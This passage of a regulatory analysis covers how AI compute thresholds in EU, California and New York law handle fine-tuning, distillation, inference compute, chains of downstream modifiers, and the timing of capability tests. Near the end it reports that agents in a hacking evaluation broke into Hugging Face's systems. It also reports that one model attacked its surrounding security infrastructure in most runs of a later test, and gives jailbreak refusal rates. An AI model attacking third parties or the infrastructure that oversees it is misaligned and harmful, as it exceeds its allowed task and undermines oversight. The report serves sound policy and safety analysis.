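The earlier American measures counted compute more crudely. Executive Order 14110 did not address fine-tuning. The Commerce Department could have filled this gap when it defined the technical conditions for reporting, but it had not done so when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper, and the order ended soon afterwards.

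SB 1047 addressed fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes two ways a model could be covered. A developer could train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or fine-tune an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version kept this structure and added a minimum cost of $10 million for the fine-tuning.

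Two developers could each use 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total and be treated differently. The first pre-trains with 1.05 × 10^26 and fine-tunes with 3.5 × 10^25, and the bill covers its model at both stages. The second pre-trains with 9 × 10^25 and fine-tunes with 5 × 10^25. On Pistillo and Villalobos' reading, the bill never applies to the second developer, because its starting model was not covered and so its fine-tuning doesn't count. The bill's separate clause for fine-tuning suggests that its drafters did not regard fine-tuning as simply more training, though a court might have done so and added the two figures together.

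| Computation by the same developer | EU, on the Commission's reading | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before release | Counts | Counts | Unclear | Counts only on top of a covered model |
| Further training after release | Counts | Counts | Unclear | Counts only on top of a covered model |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, rejects included | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |
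| Training a teacher for distillation | Need not count, though paragraph 23 pulls the other way | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |

### The case for ignoring small amounts of fine-tuning

The drawback of a simple running total is that a developer must track every minor adjustment, and one such adjustment will eventually push a model just below the threshold over it. Under Pistillo and Villalobos' 15% rule, small amounts of fine-tuning would not count. They set the figure by looking for the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement.

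They worked from the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind's 2022 study of how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls with scale.

1. They estimate from its data that loss varies by about 1% through chance.
2. To be 95% confident of a real improvement, they require a fall of about twice that, which leaves loss at 0.98 of its former value.
3. They take loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so multiplying compute by k multiplies loss by k^(−0.15).
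4. Setting k^(−0.15) equal to 0.98 gives k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is sensitive to the second step. A required fall of 1% would put the line at 7%, and a fall of 3% would put it at about 22%.

The third step is a more serious problem. In the Chinchilla paper's fitted curve, loss includes a constant of about 1.69 that no amount of compute removes, and an exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the loss above that constant. The curve gives the Chinchilla model a loss of about 1.94, so more compute can reduce only 0.25 of it. Cutting total loss by 2% means cutting that 0.25 by about 16%, which takes roughly three times the compute. By the paper's own test of detectable change, the line should therefore be far above 15%.

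Other evidence suggests that 15% is too high. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a training method called UL2R, which greatly improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. A particular skill can improve a great deal while average prediction error barely changes. No single percentage will separate harmless from dangerous fine-tuning, so it is better to treat 15% as an administrative convention than as a scientific finding.

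The convention adds up fine-tuning done in instalments, so a developer gains nothing by splitting a large stage into small ones. It also limits how far a model can exceed the threshold without being covered. A model pre-trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 14% reaches 1.08 × 10^26 and is still treated as below a 10^26 threshold, but no model can exceed 1.15 × 10^26 this way. That maximum overshoot of 15% is half the error that the EU allows in an estimate of compute.

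The paper is wrong that a 15% line would bring models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the American threshold of 10^26, and anyone borrowing the proposal should leave that claim out. Adding 15% to such a model's training gives 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take another 8.5 × 10^25, more than five times the original training. For 15% of extra training to be enough, the original model must have used at least about 8.7 × 10^25 operations.

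The mistake probably arose because 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26. It is the amount of fine-tuning that a model at the threshold would need, not the size of a model that the rule would catch. The paper then uses this number to estimate that regulators would have fewer than ten developers to watch. The correction invalidates that estimate but not the proposal itself.

### Post-training's growing share

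When Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the 15% threshold, fine-tuning usually took so little compute that the rule would have applied to almost no one. Published figures for newer models are scarce. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. The blog calls this the only case in which a developer has said so plainly. A second-hand report about one product can't establish an industry average, but it suggests that post-training can take more than half of a model's total training compute.

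If that becomes common, counting rules that produced similar totals in 2023 will produce different ones. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, so SB 53 covers it. Under the structure of SB 1047, it would have fallen well short of coverage if reinforcement learning counted as fine-tuning. The 15% line would no longer exempt most serious post-training, but it would still exempt a hospital or small firm that makes light adjustments to a model.

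The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear. The standard sequence is pre-training, fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, but *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines what happens when reinforcement learning begins before pre-training has ended. A statute with a separate rule for each stage has to specify where such a run belongs. Adding together the compute from every stage avoids this problem, which is a good reason to put the word "all" in the counting clause and list the stages only as examples.

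These details will soon matter to more developers. Maldonado notes that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that figure by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Ability that the count misses

Even a complete total of training compute can understate what a model can do, because some techniques produce more ability from the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates for several of these techniques.

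In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the larger network. Studies have found that this uses between 20% and 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The EU's annex adds the smaller model's compute to the total, and California's clause appears to do so too, but neither adjusts for the compute saved. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold for expanded models from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^25.

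Reuse of earlier models can save more. In kickstarting, trained systems demonstrate a task to a new one, which may surpass them. In one experiment, the new system needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. Reincarnation, which reuses earlier systems in reinforcement learning, needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old system but only two to five times less to beat it. The paper offers two remedies for reuse in general, including distillation. A regulator could cover every model whose teacher was above the threshold, or divide the threshold by the saving. With a tenfold saving, the threshold would fall to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

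A rule that covers every student model is easier to apply, because a developer usually knows which teacher it used. But it would also cover very small models. Six people built the distilled model Orca, and it is hard to see why they should owe a frontier developer's duties. Dividing by ten avoids that problem but applies the most favourable savings to everyone. Since several of the estimates come from game-playing systems or from language models that are now years old, a fixed discount for each technique would be out of date almost as soon as a legislature enacted it. A narrower rule that covers only developers distilling their own above-threshold models would address the hidden teacher without covering Orca.

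Inference compute, the computation used when a model answers requests, is even harder to fit into a threshold. A trained model can perform better by producing many candidate answers and selecting the best, or by working through a problem at greater length. On a mathematics benchmark, making ten times as many attempts improved results as much as using five times the training compute. For general abilities, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains continue further for mathematics and coding.

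They propose converting the excess into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request. If the developer raises that to 10^15, the model would count as one trained with 10^26 operations, 100 times the actual figure. They describe the increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as thousandfold, but it is ten-thousandfold. The example works as they intended if the higher figure is 10^14.

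A deeper problem with the proposal is that whoever runs the model sets the amount of computation for each request, and can change it at any time after release without touching the weights. The same model could be below the threshold in the morning and above it in the afternoon, or below it for one customer and above it for another at the same time. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that heavy use of inference is expensive, which limits the risk, and that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models above 10^23. A workable rule would have to be based on the most computation per request that the developer allows or expects to allow, not on what a particular user requests.

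The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. That test would have reached expanded and distilled models without a separate discount for each technique, regardless of the order of the training stages. But a developer would have had to predict its model's performance before training to know whether the bill applied. The legislature removed the test before passing the bill.

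## Compute thresholds when a model passes between developers

Few companies can afford to pre-train a large model, so many start from another company's. A threshold rule must therefore specify whether the compute already used to train that model counts toward the next company's total, and which company has the duty once the total passes the threshold. The EU and California rules each answer only part of this, so a model can pass either threshold without any company clearly having to report it.

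### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act has no rule on when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. As the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the burden of compliance could fall on the original provider, the modifier or both. Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier (a company that changes a model first developed by someone else) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a difference is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

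A modifier that can't be expected to know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold. If the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Most models in each class took more compute than the 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP assumed here, so a modifier that knows the true figure usually has a higher threshold. But it may not learn the figure. The European Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the things a provider documents for the authorities, but not among those it documents for companies that build on the model.

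A modifier that exceeds the threshold has lighter paperwork than the original provider. Its technical documentation covers only the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content cover only the data used for the modification. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

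The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it gives no calculation. The scaling exponent behind the 15% proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos offers a rough check:

(4/3)^(−0.15) ≈ 0.958

A one-third increase in compute therefore lowers the reducible part of test loss by about 4%, twice the fall that they treat as detectable, but it lowers total test loss by only about half a per cent.

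The line is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed line would catch a routine adjustment to a very large model and miss a thorough reworking of a small one. But a relative line lets developers add a great deal of compute to the largest models without crossing it. A company could add 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 6 × 10^25 and stay below the one-third line, although a new model trained with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above the systemic-risk threshold. By contrast, SB 1047's line for fine-tuning a covered model did not rise with the size of the original.

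### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose a developer releases a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A company called Alder trains it further with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result. Birch does the same to Alder's model, and Cedar does the same to Birch's. The companies are unrelated, and all supply their models in the EU.

| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the base model's compute | Share of the compute behind the model received | Running total (FLOP) |
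|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | 6 × 10^24 | n/a | n/a | 6 × 10^24 |
| Alder | 1.9 × 10^24 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Birch | 1.9 × 10^24 | 31.7% | 24.1% | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Cedar | 1.9 × 10^24 | 31.7% | 19.4% | 1.17 × 10^25 |

The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" is the base model or the model the modifier received. Every step in this chain is below a third on either reading. On the second reading, however, the allowance grows as the chain gets longer, so Birch could add up to 2.6 × 10^24 and take the total past 10^25 without Cedar.

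Cedar's model is presumed to carry systemic risk because Article 51(2) depends on the compute used to train the model, regardless of who used it. The guidelines' rule on inherited weights, in paragraph 121, also isn't limited to the provider's own earlier work.

It is much less clear who must notify the Commission. Article 52 places that duty on the provider. The base developer's model stopped at 6 × 10^24, and the model's lifecycle includes only later development by that developer or on its behalf. Alder and Birch both finished below 10^25. That leaves only Cedar, which is not a provider by the one-third figure.

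The Commission could still argue that Cedar is a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Cedar received a model below the threshold and released one above it. Cedar could answer that crossing a legal threshold doesn't change a model's abilities, and that it added less than a fifth of the compute it received. It could also point to the FAQ, which describes the one-third figure less cautiously than the guidelines: modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed it. The Commission has the better argument on the purpose of the Act, but it would have trouble defending a fine against a company that had stayed below its published figure. Designating the model wouldn't help much, because the resulting duties also fall on the provider.

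A single modifier can produce the same result if the base model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the modification uses only 22% of the original compute, and that company is in Cedar's position. The original developer would have had to notify if it had done the same additional training itself.

The two tests also measure training compute differently. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly updates the weights counts. For the 10^25 threshold, compute used for work such as generating private synthetic data also counts. If Alder had used another 10^24 FLOP to generate such data, its share for the one-third test would still have been 31.7%, but the final total would have been 1.27 × 10^25.

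The outcome also depends on what the companies know about one another. If the base developer kept its compute figure secret and Alder couldn't estimate it, Alder's threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22. Its modification used 57 times that much compute, so Alder would be a provider. Publishing the base model's compute therefore relieves Alder of duties. That is reasonable for one modification, but further down the chain, such disclosure helps to leave Cedar's model without a provider.

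The Commission could close the gap by treating whoever takes the total compute past 10^25 FLOP as the provider of the resulting model, as long as the modification exceeds a minimum size. Setting that minimum at 15% of the compute used to train the model received would cover Cedar but not a company that made only a light adjustment.

### Cursor's use of Kimi

In July 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold, but there was a prominent example by March 2026. Cursor, the coding-software company, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor did so after users spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that the base model accounted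 for only about a quarter of the final model's compute.

On that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pre-training compute, not of all compute, in which case any reinforcement learning on top would make Cursor's share larger. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May on the same Kimi checkpoint, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, though Digital Applied attributes that number to an estimate by DataCamp. These are unaudited company statements and an outside estimate, but the ratio for Composer 2 would have to be overstated about ninefold for the true value to fall below the threshold.

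So if Cursor supplies Composer 2 in the EU, it is almost certainly the provider of the modified model. A quarter of the compute came from Kimi K2.5, so the modified model passes 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on that base. The way the story came out is also a warning for regulators, who can't add up the compute in a chain unless they know which model a company started from.

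### Contractors, consortia and control of the weights

Cedar avoids the one-third threshold only because the companies are independent. If the base developer had hired Alder, Birch and Cedar to train the model, all their compute would belong to one lifecycle and the base developer would have to notify. Paragraph 51 of the European Commission's guidelines applies the same idea to whole models, so the provider is the company that commissions and markets the model, not the contractor. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

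These rules work well where there is a contract. They are harder to apply to companies that merely know one another's plans, because the guidelines don't define what it means to act on a provider's behalf. Paragraphs 60 to 71 don't mention corporate groups, so a sister company that trains the base model further for its own product could claim to be a separate downstream actor.

It can even be unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. The customer supplies the data, while the developer keeps the weights and runs the training. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ from the Commission's AI Office, under which duties may also depend on who has operational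 control over the resulting system.

Suppose a customer orders 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning on a model trained with 9 × 10^24. If the developer runs the job and keeps the weights, it has probably modified its own model, and it must notify because the total compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer hands over the weights first and the customer runs the same job, the modification uses only 22% of the original compute, and perhaps nobody must notify. The result depends on when the handover happens, although the training and the final weights are identical.

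Control is also hard to attribute to one company. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, through a training and inference platform hosted by Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison 2026). Cursor presumably chose the training, and it sells the product, so it would make little sense to treat Fireworks as the modifier just because the weights were on its machines. A drafter would do better to ask which company decides what training takes place and who may use the result.

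### Whose compute counts in California

California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap. The enacted text on Counsel Stack defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". If a laboratory trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much itself.

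*More on SB 53*, an Out of Control newsletter written while the bill was awaiting its final votes, takes the narrow view that only a developer's own compute counts. On that view, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model would have no duties as a frontier developer unless it used 10^26 operations itself. A commenter quoted the Act's counting clause and asked why a fine-tuner should not count the original training run.

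The reader is probably right about the model, and the newsletter is probably right about the developer. The clause that the reader quoted is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the finished model in the example is a frontier model. The words "the person has used" are part of the definition of a frontier developer, and they would add little if anybody's compute counted. But those words could reasonably be there only to cover runs in progress, when what matters is how much compute the developer intends to use. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, calls the total cumulative, which fits either view of whose compute counts.

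The narrow reading fits the grammar better, and a court may well prefer it because the Act carries civil penalties. It leaves a frontier model with no frontier developer, much as the EU's figures leave a systemic-risk model with no provider. The wider reading serves the Act's purpose, but the second company could apply it only if it knew how much compute the first had used. The state's yearly review of the definitions is the obvious place to address this.

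### The $500 million test

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, among other extra duties, to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the abstract in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, those it controls and those under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries.

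A rich group therefore can't avoid the label by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no income. But the Act pools only the revenue of affiliates, not their compute. If two subsidiaries each use 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, neither is a frontier developer under the narrow reading, and the group's revenue is irrelevant. A court could avoid this result by finding that the parent used all the compute, but the text doesn't require that finding.

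An independent company is always outside the revenue test in its first year. A laboratory founded in January 2027 had no revenue in 2026, so it can't count as large until January 2028, even if it earns billions in 2027. Money from investors isn't revenue, and an investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. The Act's definitions don't explain what control means. New York's original test, based on spending on compute, could have covered such a company as soon as it had paid for a large enough training run.

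When a developer is bought or sold, it is unclear which date determines its affiliates. Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue buys a small frontier developer in March 2027. If the Act's test uses current affiliates and their revenue from last year, the developer becomes large on the day of the purchase. If it uses the group as it stood last year, the developer stays small until January 2028. The first reading is more natural, but if a group sells its laboratory, the laboratory may stop being large on the day of the sale because it loses its rich affiliates, even though its staff and models haven't changed. A drafter could prevent both the delay after a purchase and the immediate change after a sale by counting anyone who is an affiliate now or was one at any time in the preceding year.

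Large companies can also stay outside the law by having another company do the training. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, and expects most of those that want a frontier model to license and customise one. Some might instead pay a small laboratory to train one. In the EU, a bank that commissioned a model and placed it on the market would be its provider. In California, the bank might have "initiated the training", but to be covered it would also have to be the person that used the computing power.

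### When the model or the company is sold

When a developer sells a model, the buyer can acquire the weights without the regulatory duties attached to them. A sale of the developer's shares usually doesn't have this effect, because the legal person that trained the model still exists and keeps its duties.

SB 53's definition of deployment excludes supplying a model to a third party primarily to develop or evaluate it. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and sells it, unfinished, to a company that adds 10^25 and releases it. The laboratory has arguably never deployed the model. The company has deployed it but has not itself used 10^26 operations, so on the narrow reading it isn't a frontier developer, and nobody owes the transparency report. The laboratory would have owed one if it had finished and released the model before selling it. On the wider reading the company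 owes the report, which is a strong reason for the legislature to adopt that reading expressly.

None of the EU guidelines' examples of who is a provider involves a sale. A buyer that trains the model further looks like any other downstream modifier, so it gets the one-third allowance even though it now owns everything the seller had.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed transfers. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient would have become the large developer and taken on the duties from then on. This would have covered the buyer of the unfinished model but not an exclusive licensee, because the developer would have kept some of the rights. According to National Law Review, the Act exempts universities doing academic research only if they don't later transfer intellectual property rights to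 commercial entities.

The amendment Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the definition that contained the transfer clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a revenue test replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer. California's definitions, on which New York modelled the change, have no transfer clause. A company buying a model should therefore check the consolidated New York text to see whether the seller's duties come with it.

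## Capability thresholds and the timing of tests

Some rules set a capability threshold, a level of model ability above which a developer owes safeguards, either in place of a compute threshold or alongside one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

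A capability threshold applies regardless of how many companies trained the model or whose compute they used. The test result, however, depends heavily on when the developer tests the model and in what state. The compute used to train a finished set of weights is fixed, but the same weights can do more once somebody gives them tools, better instructions or more time to work.

Suppose a law requires safeguards for any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks in a test before release. The developer gives its model one attempt at each task, and it solves 10%. After release, the developer adds software that lets the model try ten times and keep whichever attempt works. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the share of tasks that the model solves becomes:

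1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The weights are the same, but the model now solves 65% of the tasks. If the developer had added the software before the test, it would have had to apply safeguards. The true gain would be smaller, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that fails once often fails the same way again. But repeated attempts are useful in hacking, since an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked.

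### How far results move

A test can misrepresent a model's capability if the tested version refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A regulator who measured danger by the share of harmful requests answered (8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol) would conclude that Sol was almost five times as dangerous, although Astra is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

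OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because anyone who removes the refusals gets the underlying ability. Under its framework, the company should also use the highest settings and the best supporting software available, and should fine-tune the model if it plans to publish the weights. Even then, it treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

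The age of the test questions matters too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data (contamination), so it built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Because Astra's score on the original test was already perfect, rerunning that test on a stronger version couldn't show any improvement.

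Testers can also miss a behaviour because they haven't thought to look for it. In July 2026, agents running a hacking evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then built a test with very hard tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The test measures a tendency rather than an ability, but the timing problem is the same, because OpenAI designed it only after the break-in.

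These results compare two models under the same conditions. A drafter would learn more from results for one model under several conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of that kind, such as ten times as many attempts matching five times the training compute, but the models behind them are several generations old, so the size of the effect today could be quite different.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using perplexity, which depends less on such choices. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began resolving open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further major abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

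Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A perplexity threshold would therefore miss one of the main ways a model improves after a test. The figures also come from OpenAI's private code, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

### When developers have to test

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to choose an interval between tests. Its first policy, from 2023, called for them every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy versions that a 2024 round finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

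In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The version effective from July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) keeps capability thresholds but doesn't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. Instead, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety, though Anthropic will not commit to meeting all of the policy's industry-wide recommendations alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports but notes that they largely rely on self-reporting.

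OpenAI's framework ties testing to events. The company tests every frontier model that it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. It also tests after a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. If forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, it tests an intermediate version.

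The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on regular early-warning tests. The company sets an alert level low enough to flag models that might become dangerous before the next round of tests.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter combines all these methods. Signatories choose trigger points for lighter tests during development, which they can define by time, training compute, compute used to run the model, or tools. They carry out a full assessment before placing the model on the market.

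| Framework | By the calendar | By event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months | Extra updates on the risks of individual models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval | Before release; before use of significant internal agents; after significant changes in deployment; during development if forecasts justify it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular early-warning tests | Safety review before release once a model reaches a critical level, and before some large-scale internal use |
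| EU Code, July 2025 | Updated report every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | At trigger points in development; before placing on the market; before a deliberate material change reaches the market |

The event-based rules share a weakness in letting the developer decide whether the event has happened. Kwon and Casper point out that, under the Code, providers decide for themselves what counts as a material change. OpenAI's framework covers small updates and distilled models only if their capabilities increase "unexpectedly", which the company can't know until it has tested them in some way. If the parent model was below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safeguards for a fine-tuned or distilled version unless the company has reason to suspect a significant gain. A developer following such a rule could test a general model, find it safe, and then specialise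 it in hacking without a full retest.

Some thresholds also take a long time to measure. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. By the time a company confirms this, it has been using the model for months. The other test, whether the model is a superhuman research agent, partly compensates for the delay because it is an earlier indicator.

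A rival's release date can also matter. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. A model with the same test results could therefore need fewer safeguards if OpenAI released it after the rival's model.

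### Astra and the duties during development

Most safeguards are due before deployment at OpenAI's High level, but during development at its Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. For cybersecurity, the 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

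On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model where that work didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. These measures started 25 days before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

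OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, it classified a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

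Read strictly, the framework required OpenAI to specify a Critical standard before developing the model further. The company's posts describe controls for Astra but don't set out a general standard, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI could answer that in August it only suspected Critical capability, and that its new security requirements amounted to the missing standard. Under a voluntary policy, the company itself decides whether those answers are adequate. A statute based on the same wording would have to state whether suspicion is enough to stop training, and who approves the standard that lets it resume.

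The Hugging Face break-in also shows that a test can cause harm. The agents attacked a third party during an evaluation, so safeguards required by law only after a bad result would have come too late. Developers need to contain a model before they test it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

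OpenAI was still using the Critical label that month. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company gave that rating to a specialised hacking model after rating the model's predecessor High.

### Rebutting the presumption in the EU

A provider that notifies the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. The Commission explains the procedure in paragraphs 33 to 42 of its guidelines.

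Because notification can come before training, the provider may rely on forecasts, such as benchmark results predicted from scaling analyses. The Commission strongly advises including any other information relevant to capability, such as which tools the provider expects the model to use and how much text it will be able to handle. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That is likely to be harder the further the model's compute exceeds 10^25.

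Existing or planned safeguards don't count at this stage, so a refusal rate like Astra's would not help a provider, although it could later form part of the mitigation that the Act requires. OpenAI likewise tests models without refusals.

Filing a rebuttal doesn't suspend any duties, which end only when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, the provider sees a draft decision and can respond.

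The Commission compares the model with those that are most advanced at the time of notification, which creates a sequencing gap. Suppose two providers end up with identical models, each trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

- The first plans the full amount from the outset and forecasts that its model will match today's leaders in nine months, when training ends. It has to notify now, and its rebuttal probably fails.
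- The second plans 9 × 10^24 and decides nine months later to add 3 × 10^24. It notifies then. The leading models have improved in the meantime, so its rebuttal may succeed.

The second provider's result is defensible because its model is no longer among the most advanced. Keeping the first provider under the heavier duties is harder to justify. The guidelines let the provider of a designated model ask for reassessment after six months, but they don't describe a similar option for a provider whose rebuttal failed. Giving that provider the same right would largely close the gap.

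It can also be hard to tell when a provider must notify again. The duty arises if the facts change substantially or if the provider's information turns out to have been substantially incomplete or wrong. Suppose the Commission accepts that a model is well behind the leaders, and the provider then lets it browse the web and run code, which leaves the compute total unchanged. If the provider described the model as working without tools, it clearly has to consider notifying again. If its filing never mentioned tools, it could argue that the decision didn't depend on them, and the Commission would have to reply that the filing was incomplete. The Commission could avoid this dispute by stating in every acceptance which version, tools and settings it covers.

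### Designation by the Commission

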